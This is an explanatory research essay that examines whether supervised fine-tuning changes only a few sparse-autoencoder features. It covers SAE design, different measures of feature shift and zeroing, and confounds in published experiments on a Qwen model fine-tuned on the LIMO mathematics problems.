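# Does supervised fine-tuning change only a few sparse-autoencoder features? Measurements of feature shift, zeroing experiments and their confounds

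## Sparse autoencoders, feature shift and feature zeroing

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on example prompts and answers, so that it learns to predict the answers. Developers use it to make a general model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or solve mathematics problems. SFT can alter every weight in the model, and researchers can learn very little from the altered weights about how the model's internal processing has changed. Many researchers therefore compare the model's internal activity before and after SFT. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents the activity as a short list of active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

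In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematics and reported that the training mainly shifted a small set of features. Zeroing those features made the model's accuracy on mathematics drop rapidly, while zeroing random features left it still good at mathematics. If this holds in general, a developer could list, feature by feature, what a round of fine-tuning has changed. But "shifted" and "zeroing" each have more than one definition, and whether the result holds depends a good deal on which definitions are used.

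### What fine-tuning changes

An SFT dataset is a collection of prompts qᵢ, each with a desired answer aᵢ. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to make this loss small, in the form that Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes it:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ; θ)

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. The loss has no term for features or for the size of the change, so a change confined to a few features would be an empirical finding about training.

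These studies usually examine activity in the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind most language models, holds one vector of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, the residual stream, which is therefore a running sum of the layers' outputs. Later layers work from this sum, so an edit at one layer can alter the computation in all the layers after it. In Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model that Chopra studied, the vector has 1,152 numbers and there are 26 layers.

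The obvious way to compare two models would be number by number, or neuron by neuron. The trouble is that single neurons mix meanings. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 1,152 dimensions has room for only 1,152 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can store more features than that if their directions overlap somewhat and few of them are active at once. Each neuron then carries a fragment of many features. (Superposition is not the only possible cause. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular directions also give mixed neurons if they are merely rotated away from the neuron axes.)

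### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the mixing, in two stages. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W and adds a bias b. This gives one number per feature, the pre-activation, and an activation rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

f = σ(Wx + b)

The result f is the code, and its entry fⱼ is the activation of feature j. The decoder rebuilds the vector. Every feature has a fixed direction dⱼ, and the decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its activation, together with a constant vector c:

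x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the encoder's rows as detectors that determine when a feature is present, and the decoder's columns as the features' directions. The dictionary has m features, and m is much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues used 4,096 features for 512 neurons in their main run, and Chopra used 16,384 to 262,144 features for vectors of 1,152 numbers.

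The rebuilt vector is only an approximation. The difference ε = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, and in the autoencoders that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained on a small model called Pythia-70M, it made up between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in x. In its basic form, SAE training minimises the squared length of this error plus a penalty on the activations:

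‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The constant λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes feature activity. Without this penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of features for every token, and the code would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

Three activation rules are common. The table applies each of them to the same four pre-activations.

| Rule | Activation of feature j | Code for pre-activations (2.0, 0.3, −1.0, 0.8) |
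|---|---|---|
| ReLU | the pre-activation if positive, otherwise 0 | (2.0, 0.3, 0, 0.8) |
| TopK, with k = 1 | the pre-activation if among the k largest, otherwise 0 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, with threshold 0.5 | the pre-activation if above the feature's threshold, otherwise 0 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0.8) |

ReLU needs the penalty above to stay sparse, but Shi and colleagues explain that the penalty also biases activation magnitudes downward during training, because it favours small activations even when the right features are active. TopK fixes the number of active features directly. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced for sparse autoencoders, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

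The choice of activation rule affects any later measurement of change. Under TopK, a feature can switch off because another feature's pre-activation rose and displaced it from the top k, even though its own pre-activation did not change. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the activation from 0 to 0.51.

A dictionary's L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, an open-source SAE library, shows how to compute it by counting the activations above zero on each token and averaging the counts. L0 is typically a tiny fraction of the dictionary's size. For Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues tried autoencoders with an L0 between 13 and 109.

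Some features never fire. These dead features arise during training, because a feature that has stopped firing receives little further training. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90 per cent of the features in a very wide dictionary can die without steps to prevent it, while one improved training method kept the figure to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to point towards inputs the SAE was reconstructing badly. Dead features distort any statement about a fraction of the dictionary. If 90 per cent are dead, the top 1 per cent of all features is the top 10 per cent of live features.

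Here, a feature is one dimension of the SAE's code, together with its decoder direction. Shi and colleagues call these dimensions "latents" because it is still an open question whether they correspond to units that the model uses.

### Measuring shift and concentration

To measure what fine-tuning did, a researcher runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and encodes both sets of activations, in the simplest design with the same SAE. (The original may itself be an instruction-tuned model; "original" only means before the fine-tuning under study.) Write fⱼ(t) for the activation of feature j on token t in the original model, f′ⱼ(t) for its activation in the fine-tuned model, and T for the number of tokens. The shift of feature j then has three common forms:

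- mean absolute difference: (1/T) Σₜ |f′ⱼ(t) − fⱼ(t)|
- mean squared difference: (1/T) Σₜ (f′ⱼ(t) − fⱼ(t))²
- difference of means: (1/T) Σₜ f′ⱼ(t) − (1/T) Σₜ fⱼ(t)

The mean absolute difference counts every change in proportion to its size. The mean squared difference gives extra weight to large changes, so one token with a change of 10 counts as much as a hundred tokens with a change of 1. The difference of means keeps its sign, which shows whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened the feature overall, but increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others. Researchers ignore the sign when they rank features. Zhang and colleagues write out the squared form, but they use it to compare different prompts with the same weights.

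All three forms depend on the scale of the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that lengthening a decoder direction and shrinking its activation by the same factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, doubling dⱼ and halving fⱼ halves the feature's mean absolute difference and quarters its mean squared difference. Shifts are comparable between features only if all the directions have the same length, which Bricken and colleagues fixed at 1.

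Concentration is the share of the total shift that the k most shifted features hold. With sⱼ for the size of feature j's shift, whichever form is in use:

C(k) = (sum of the k largest sⱼ) / (sum of all sⱼ)

If all m features shifted equally, C(k) would be k/m. A sparse code easily exceeds this baseline whatever the fine-tuning did, because features that are inactive on the test text in both models have a shift of exactly zero, which concentrates the total shift in the remaining features.

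### Two ways of zeroing a feature

Shift describes a difference between two models. Zeroing, also called ablation, is an experiment on one of them. The researcher chooses a set S of features, sets them to zero while the model runs, and looks at what the model can no longer do. The two ways of doing this give the rest of the network different vectors.

The replacement version encodes x, sets the chosen activations to zero, decodes the edited code and puts the result in the place of x:

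x_replace = c + Σ fⱼdⱼ, summed over the features outside S

The subtraction version leaves x where it is and takes away only what the chosen features contributed:

x_subtract = x − Σ fⱼdⱼ, summed over the features in S

The two results differ by exactly the reconstruction error ε, which only subtraction keeps. Bricken and colleagues used subtraction. SAELens supports both methods. An SAE attached to a model replaces the activation by default, and the `use_error_term` setting adds the error back.

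The reconstruction error may be a small part of the variance, but models can depend on it heavily. Marks and colleagues tested which features and error terms Pythia-70M needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, and found that removing the errors in the residual stream "severely disrupts the model". *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing such errors from a circuit for the same kind of task in the larger Gemma 2 2B completely destroyed performance. When an experiment replaces the model's activations with an edited reconstruction, therefore, some of the damage may come from the lost error rather than from zeroing the chosen features. The proper baseline is the model's accuracy on the unedited reconstruction, with no feature zeroed, rather than its ordinary accuracy.

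### A worked example with four features

In a small example, activation vectors have two numbers and a ReLU dictionary has four features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (−1, 0) and d₄ = (0, −1). The encoder's rows equal these directions, c is zero, and the biases are −1 for features 1 to 3 and −50 for feature 4. Feature 4 is effectively dead because it activates only when the vector's second number is below −50. The test text has two tokens, A and B.

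| | Activation vector x | Code f | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, token A | (4, 2) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Original, token B | (2, 3) | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Fine-tuned, token A | (7, 3) | (6, 2, 0, 0) | (6, 2) |
| Fine-tuned, token B | (5, 2) | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 1) |

For token A in the original model, feature 1 has a pre-activation of 4 − 1 = 3 and feature 2 has a pre-activation of 2 − 1 = 1. The other two pre-activations are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. L0 is 2 in both models, and the reconstruction error is always (1, 1).

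Fine-tuning raised feature 1 by 3 on both tokens. It raised feature 2 by 1 on token A and lowered it by 1 on token B. The three forms of shift turn these changes into different figures:

| Form of shift | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4 | Share of the top feature, C(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Mean squared difference | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Difference of means | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

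The same two models, on the same text, therefore have a concentration of 75, 90 or 100 per cent, depending on the form of shift. The percentage means little unless the form is known.

Zeroing feature 1 in the fine-tuned model on token A, where x is (7, 3), gives (0, 2) by replacement and (1, 3) by subtraction. Both methods remove all 6 units of the feature, including the 3 that were there before fine-tuning. Zeroing feature 3, which is inactive on this token, serves as a control. Subtraction leaves x unchanged, but replacement changes it to (6, 2) even though feature 3 contributed nothing to it.

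### Three claims in one

The claim that SFT mainly changes a few features which carry the trained skill combines three claims. The first is that the shift is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, and the evidence for this comes from comparing activations. The second is that the shifted features relate to the task, which is tested by examining which texts activate them. The third is that the model's performance on the task depends on those features, which is tested by an intervention such as zeroing.

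A shift concentrated in a few features may be unrelated to the task. Training answers share a layout, length and tone as well as a subject, and the features that moved most could reflect any of these. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on school mathematics problems and looked for the features that the resulting change in activations most often switched on or off. Of ten such features at layer 7, five had descriptions unrelated to the training task. Fine-tuning could also produce a relevant change that isn't concentrated, by slightly strengthening thousands of mathematical features.

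A feature can also be relevant to mathematics, and fire reliably on it, without the model depending on that feature to get its answers. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Gurnee and colleagues of single neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

A model can depend on features that have not shifted. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's ability to choose the right verb form by fixing a few features at their average values, and they had not fine-tuned the model. A model that solves equations must also process digits and keep track of sentences, and zeroing the features for either would damage its mathematics and many other abilities, whether or not SFT had changed those features.

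## The experiment behind the claim: a Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics

Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict, before running SFT, which subjects a model would get worse at. To do that, they needed a short list of the features that the training would shift. Their finding that a few features account for much of the shift, and the zeroing experiment that goes with it, lay the groundwork for this prediction. Most of the other tests in the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, concern the prediction itself, though several are also relevant to whether the shifted features have anything to do with mathematics.

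### The model, the data and the autoencoder

The main model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion weights and was already trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on LIMO, a set of 817 difficult mathematics problems with long worked answers. Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*, 2025) selected these problems from tens of millions of candidates. They dropped problems that a small mathematical model could solve in a few attempts, then kept those that much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, still rarely solved. They took answers from official solutions, human experts and AI models, choosing ones that spell out the difficult steps and frequently check intermediate results.

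Such answers teach a style of writing as well as mathematics. Ye and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, and it began writing "Wait, no" and going back over its calculations. When they compared training sets of different quality, the models trained on better answers wrote longer responses and used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" more often.

Ye and colleagues believe that a model like this has already learned the mathematics it needs, and that the examples mostly show it how to use that knowledge. As evidence, they trained an older Qwen model of the same size, whose original training data had included poorer mathematics, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the newer model scored 57.1 per cent. If they are right, LIMO is a favourable place to look for a small change, because training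 that alters how a model approaches a problem might well affect fewer features than training on an unfamiliar language or new facts. Zhang and colleagues also kept the training short, going through the data 10 times in batches of 256 examples, or about 32 updates of the weights.

SFT raised accuracy on Math-LightEval, a benchmark of competition problems, from 74.7 to 81.3 per cent. It therefore improved a skill that the original model largely had already.

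Zhang and colleagues used a ReLU autoencoder with 28,672 features on the residual stream at layer 25 of the model's 28. This layer is so close to the output that a shift there may partly reflect which words the model is about to write. They trained the autoencoder on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and then applied it to a chat model working through mathematics. An autoencoder can reconstruct such a model's activations poorly. *Training superior sparse autoencoders for instruct models*, a post that covers the same Qwen model, reports mean squared reconstruction errors of 5.20 and 1.51 for two conventional training methods, against 0.65 for a method designed for instruction-tuned models. Those were different autoencoders, so the figures don't measure the error of the one used here, but they show how much the training method matters for this model.

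### What 25 per cent of the shift amounts to

After SFT, the 100 features that had shifted most accounted for 25 per cent of the total shift, though they make up only 0.35 per cent of the dictionary. Their average shift was about 95 times that of the other 28,572 features, which together accounted for the remaining 75 per cent.

The factor of 72 is based on the assumption that every feature in the dictionary could shift. If 90 per cent of the features were inactive on the test text in both models, the top 100 would be 3.5 per cent of the remaining features, and their 25 per cent would be about seven times an even share.

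Zhang and colleagues compare the result with the raw activations of the residual stream, where the top 1 per cent of dimensions account for a smaller share of the shift and the change is spread fairly evenly. The contrast is a good reason to look for the change in feature space. It is weaker as evidence about SFT, because raw activations are almost never exactly zero, so silent dimensions do not inflate their concentration as silent features can.

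The figure also depends on how shift is measured. Suppose that the top 100 features all shifted by the same large amount, r times as much as each of the others, and that the other 28,572 all shifted by the same small amount. The two shares are then

absolute share = 100r / (100r + 28,572)

squared share = 100r² / (100r² + 28,572)

If the absolute share is 25 per cent, r must be about 95, and the squared share is about 97 per cent. If the squared share is 25 per cent, r must be only about 9.8, and the absolute share is about 3 per cent. The last row of the table drops the assumption that the other features are all alike.

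| Pattern of shifts | Top 100's share of absolute change | Top 100's share of squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Each top feature shifts 95 times as much as each other feature | 25% | 97% |
| Each top feature shifts 9.8 times as much as each other feature | 3% | 25% |
| 300 other features shift as much as the top 100, and the rest not at all | 25% | 25% |

If the 25 per cent is a share of squared change, the form that Zhang and colleagues write out for prompts, the result is much less striking than it sounds. Under the two-level pattern, the top 100 features would hold only 3 per cent of the absolute change, so it would be hard to argue that SFT "mainly" shifts them. If the 25 per cent is a share of absolute change, those features could hold almost all of the squared change. The real shifts surely follow a smoother curve than any row of the table, and one point is not enough to determine its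 shape.

### Predicting the shifted features from a prompt

To predict the shift before training, Zhang and colleagues used in-context learning (ICL) as a proxy for SFT. In ICL, a model does a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The researchers put two LIMO problems and their answers before a third problem, recorded the original model's activations over 20,000 tokens with and without the examples, and selected the features that differed most.

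Of the 100 features that the prompt shifted most, 57 were also among the 100 that SFT shifted most. The overlap was 62 when a dataset of programming problems replaced LIMO, and 57 with a dataset of conversations about men's mental health. Two random sets of 100 features would share 0.35 features on average, so chance cannot explain these overlaps. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the raw values of the residual stream, the overlap was quite low.

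The overlap has at least two possible causes. SFT and worked examples may both strengthen the features that a task needs, as Zhang and colleagues interpret it. Alternatively, the features most active on mathematical text may shift most under any change of prompt or weights. The examples also convey a style of writing as well as mathematics. One of the LIMO answers in the prompt opens with "Okay, so I have this problem" and ends with a final-answer heading and a boxed result, and the fine-tuned model learned from hundreds of answers in that style.

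Most of the remaining tests use the features predicted from prompts. Given the overlap above, 43 of the 100 predicted features were not among the 100 that SFT shifted most, so a result for one list may not hold for the other.

| Test | Features tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total shift | measured after SFT | top 100 hold 25% |
| Zeroing | measured after SFT | accuracy falls fast; with random features it stays high |
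| Labels | predicted from prompts | 93% of the top 100 count as mathematical |
| Recall | predicted from prompts | top 500 include 63% of sampled mathematical features and 7% of sampled code features |
| Training through selected features | predicted from prompts | 76.9% accuracy, against 74.0% with random features |
| Forecast of changes in other subjects | predicted from prompts | correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 |

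### Are the predicted features mathematical?

For the labels, Zhang and colleagues ran the autoencoder on three kinds of text: LIMO, programming problems and general dialogue. They collected the ten samples that activated each feature most strongly and had a language model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, decide whether these were mathematics, code or dialogue. Among the predicted features, 89 per cent of the top 50, 93 per cent of the top 100 and 92 per cent of the top 200 came out as mathematical. (Since 89 per cent of 50 is not a whole number of features, the figures are presumably averages over several runs.)

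High percentages would mean little if most of the dictionary carried the same label. The recall test allows a rough estimate of how common the mathematical label is. Zhang and colleagues took 100 features labelled mathematical and 100 labelled code, and found 63 of the mathematical features and 7 of the code features among the top 500 predicted features. If the 100 mathematical features were a random sample, the top 500 contain about 63 per cent of all the mathematical features in the dictionary. The dictionary then has at most about 800 mathematical features, or 3 per cent of the total, which is far below 93 per cent.

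The predicted features therefore respond to LIMO's text much more than a typical feature does, but it is less certain that they respond to its mathematics. All the mathematical text used in the labelling came from LIMO, and the labeller had to choose among three categories. A feature that fires on "Wait", on a habit of double-checking or on a boxed answer would also have its strongest examples in LIMO, and would get the mathematical label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) warns that high automatic interpretation scores do not guarantee that an autoencoder has found features that matter to the model's computation, and recommends routine comparison with randomized baselines. Chopra's finding that half of the often-switched features in Gemma 3 1B had unrelated descriptions also suggests caution, although Chopra selected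 the features differently and did not restrict the descriptions to three categories.

### Forecasting the damage to other subjects

Zhang and colleagues make the forecast with their SAE-based transferability score, which measures how closely the predicted features are tied to each subject. One version uses the features' activations on 10,000 tokens of the subject's text. The other uses in-context learning again and measures how examples from the subject shift the same features. Accuracy should change a lot after SFT on LIMO in subjects with high scores.

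They checked the scores against MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, usually with ten options per question. The table gives the correlation between the score and the size of the actual change in accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Fine-tuned model | Activation version | In-context version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
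| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

For Qwen models trained on the programming and health datasets, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.71. Zhang and colleagues report correlations above 0.75 in the abstract on the conference's page, but above 0.7 in the published abstract. The health result exceeds only the lower threshold, and the activation version for Gemma, at 0.60, is below both.

Several comparisons suggest that identifying the shifted features helps predict the change in accuracy. For the Qwen model, the score had a correlation of 0.79 with that change. Using a subject's feature activations without first picking out the shifted features gave 0.08, and using the similarity between a subject's activations and those on the training data gave 0.11. Comparing the model's ordinary activations before and after SFT gave 0.61, but this requires the finished model, so it cannot forecast the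 change. Features further down the list of predicted shifts gave weaker correlations than those at the top, as expected if the features that shifted most were the ones that mattered to behaviour.

However, the correlations are based on few data points. Zhang and colleagues evaluated only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. Even if they used eight subjects, four from each end, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.78 would run from about 0.17 to 0.96. Their three runs gave nearly identical values, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few subjects.

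The same forecast failed for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Math-LightEval with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The features predicted from worked examples overlapped much less with those that actually shifted, and the score correlated poorly with the changes in accuracy. The correlation became strong again when they used the measured features instead. They conclude that the features are hard to predict because reinforcement learning has no set of example answers to place in the prompt. For the claim about SFT, this result shows that predicted features can differ from measured ones, and it gives some direct evidence that measured shifts track changes in behaviour.

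### Skill or style

The MMLU-Pro results also raise doubt about what the Qwen model learned. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on Math-LightEval but fell by 2.9 points on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. It also fell by 9.8 points in engineering, 6.4 in chemistry and 5.2 in physics, but hardly changed in law and history. Llama lost 12.0 points in engineering and 0.9 in mathematics, while Gemma lost 9.3 in engineering and gained 1.4 in mathematics.

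Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the known tendency of SFT to generalize poorly, but a change in answer style could produce much of the same pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *STS (SAE-based Transferability Score)* (2026), the code that accompanies the paper, that they scored the models with the official MMLU-Pro evaluation. The standard procedure gives the model five worked examples, then searches its response for the words "answer is" and a letter. If this search and a similar second one find nothing, the program picks an option at random. A model newly trained to reason at length and put its result in a box may never write the expected phrase, or may run out of space before writing it. In a subject where the model scores 40 per cent, picking at random for a third of the questions would lower the score by about 10 points, even if the model had lost no knowledge.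 Engineering questions often need long calculations, so they would be among the most exposed to this problem.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They added 220 examples from engineering and law to the LIMO training data, and engineering performance improved substantially as the share of engineering examples grew. The Qwen model had generated the answers in these extra examples before SFT, so training on them could hardly teach it new engineering, but it could help restore how the model used to answer such questions. With a mixture based on the transferability score, accuracy on Math-LightEval still reached 80.1 per cent, so most of the gain in mathematics remained.

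The gain in mathematics can still be real, since checking one's work is part of being good at mathematics, and a model that rechecks its steps will get more problems right. But this doesn't establish what the shifted features represent. The top 100 could include a feature for doubt and revision, one for boxed answers and one for modular arithmetic, and only the last would be mathematical in the sense that the label suggests.

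### Training through a few thousand features

Zhang and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the model depends on the features. The first adds to features instead of removing them. They chose five layers, took 3,000 predicted features at each, and inserted a trainable linear map there. Each map turns the activations of its layer's chosen features into a vector and adds it to the residual stream. They then trained only these five maps on LIMO and froze the rest of the model.

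| Features per layer | Before training | Random features | Predicted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.7% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| 3,000 | 74.7% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The maps raised accuracy by 2.2 points with 3,000 features per layer, a third of the gain from ordinary SFT, and by 0.9 points with 1,000. Math-LightEval derives from a benchmark with 5,000 test problems. If Zhang and colleagues used them all, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Noise is then very unlikely to explain the 2.9-point difference between predicted and random features, but it could explain the 1.4-point difference.

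This shows that a model can improve somewhat when training acts only through these features, but not that ordinary SFT works through them. The experiment also used 3,000 features per layer, far more than the 100 that held a quarter of the shift. The comparison with random features is uneven too. The map multiplies each feature's activation by trainable weights, so a feature that is inactive on mathematics adds nothing to the output, and training cannot adjust its weights. A map whose input features were mostly inactive could not have learned much, whatever those features represent.

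### The zeroing experiment

In the second intervention, the zeroing experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics fell quickly as they zeroed more of the features that SFT had shifted most, but stayed high when they zeroed random ones. This large contrast makes it very unlikely that the shifted features are irrelevant to the model's accuracy. The paper leaves out details needed to judge how much more the contrast establishes.

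It does not specify whether the shifted features were zeroed in the original or the fine-tuned model. The original model already solved 74.7 per cent of the problems, and the fine-tuned model solved 81.3 per cent. If the features were zeroed in the fine-tuned model and carried only what SFT had added, accuracy should fall to about 74.7 per cent. A fall well below that would mean that zeroing had also destroyed something the model could do before SFT. That is quite possible, because zeroing also removes the activation that a feature had before SFT. Restoring the feature's old value would be a closer test of what training added. If the features were zeroed in the original model, the experiment shows that the model's mathematical performance depends on these features in general, and has no direct bearing on the 6.6-point gain.

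Zeroing the same features in both the original and the fine-tuned model would help show what SFT changed. If both models lost the same amount of accuracy, the original would already have needed those features for mathematics, and SFT would only have made them more or less active. If the fine-tuned model lost much more, SFT would have made it more dependent on them.

The paper does not report the number of random selections either, or any attempt to match them to the shifted features. The result of a single selection could be due to chance. Matching matters more, because random features are mostly inactive on mathematical text, so zeroing them removes very little. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues provide with their code cover feature extraction, the transferability score and the MMLU-Pro evaluation, but do not mention zeroing.

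The treatment of the reconstruction error is another gap, though a less serious one here. If the experiment used the replacement version of zeroing, the model also lost this error, which may be large when an autoencoder trained on web pages encodes mathematical chat. But the random condition would have lost it too, and accuracy there stayed high, so the lost error alone cannot explain the difference between the two conditions. Losing it could still have made the model more fragile, so that zeroing active features did more damage than it would have in the intact residual stream.

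The way answers are scored might also explain the drop in accuracy. The LIMO prompts instruct the model to put its final answer in a box, and programs that grade competition mathematics commonly read the answer from there. If some of the most shifted features control how the model finishes a response, zeroing them could prevent the box from appearing, and measured accuracy would collapse even where the working was correct. Counting how many of the zeroed model's responses still ended in a boxed answer, and grading the working of those that did not, would show whether the model had lost mathematical ability or only the ability to format its answers.

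## Comparing features before and after fine-tuning with one fixed autoencoder

A feature's shift is meaningful only if feature 500 of the original model and feature 500 of the fine-tuned model are the same feature. Separately trained SAEs number their features differently, so many studies use one fixed SAE, usually trained on the original model, and run both models' activations through it.

### When one autoencoder can serve two models

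An SAE trained on one model may describe another badly, so a change in the code could come from the SAE rather than from fine-tuning. Early tests in 2024 compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chat models that developers make from them, and the results were mostly encouraging. SAEs trained on a middle layer of the base models Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on those versions. However, fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, have unusually large activations, and the SAEs reconstructed these very badly in the model they were not trained on. Transfer failed altogether for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights that differ unusually strongly from those of the base model.

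In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK autoencoders on 2 billion tokens of web text, one each at an early, a middle and a late layer of every base model. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, 100 of them active on each token. They then changed first the text and then the model, and measured how much variance the reconstruction left unexplained. Moving from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Keeping the chat conversations but moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the transferred ones. The losses were minimal throughout in the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training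 data.

In these models, changing the text disturbed a fixed SAE more than changing the model did, so a fair comparison requires running both models on the same text. Chat models also go through much more training than a single round of SFT, usually including reinforcement learning. A fixed SAE should transfer more easily to a model fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems, like the one Zhang and colleagues studied.

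How well an autoencoder transfers also depends on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest. Zhang and colleagues used layer 25 of 28 in a different model, so their layer is in the range where transfer becomes doubtful.

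A good reconstruction does not guarantee that each feature has kept its meaning. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) show that in a linear autoencoder, which has no activation rule, many different sets of directions span the same space and reconstruct it equally well but divide the information differently among the features. The argument also applies when the directions stay fixed and the model's activations rotate. For example, if a concept produces the activation vector (3, 0) and the two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code is (3, 0). If training rotates all the activations by 45 degrees, the concept's activation vector and its code both become about (2.1, 2.1). The reconstruction is perfect both times, yet feature 1 seems to have weakened and feature 2 to have appeared.

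A real SAE limits how many features can be active, so it cannot absorb every rotation in this way. Still, Gupte and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text that the previous round's model had written, and compared them with models trained on equal amounts of real text. The original SAE became increasingly poor at reconstructing the activations of the models trained on synthetic text, and in Gemma the gap was largest at the late layer. Training the SAE further largely repaired the reconstruction. In Pythia, however, simple classifiers that used only the one, two or five most useful features still performed worse than in the comparison model, while classifiers that used all the features recovered. The information was still there but had spread over more features. The results for Gemma were mixed. The models trained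 on synthetic text had also deteriorated far more than models normally do under SFT. Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ended at 2.13 times that of the comparison model.

### Which features two models share on the same token

If the base and chat models had almost identical activations, it would be no surprise that one SAE fits both. Galichin and colleagues wanted to know whether this explains the transfer. They ran each pair of models on the same web text and selected the tokens on which the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) These made up 13.0 per cent of tokens in the early layers, 17.1 per cent in the middle layers and 12.7 per cent in the late layers. On the selected tokens they calculated two ratios:

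explained ratio = (mean squared error of the SAE on the chat activation) / (mean squared difference between the chat and base activations)

intersection ratio = (number of features active in both models) / (number of features active in at least one of them)

An explained ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is, so the SAE has captured some of what changed. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. It equals n/(200 − n) when each model has 100 active features and n of them are shared, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 features.

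Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, rather than creating new ones. In a case study of Gemma 2 2B, they also found that features in the base model's dictionary help control whether the chat model refuses harmful requests. However, using a fixed dictionary favours the conclusion that few features are new, because the autoencoder's code can only include features already in the dictionary.

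The low overlap may overstate how much the features changed overall, because it covers only the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which the models differed most. An explained ratio of 0.7 also means that the SAE's error was 70 per cent as large as the difference it was meant to capture, so some of the turnover may come from imperfect encoding. This problem is probably worse on more typical tokens, where the models differ less. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 have a squared difference of only 2 per cent of their squared length, which is less than the error of many SAEs. The intersection ratio also counts all active features equally, so under TopK, a weak feature that slips from 100th to 101st place lowers the ratio as much as the loss of the strongest feature does.

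### Nearly identical activations, very different codes

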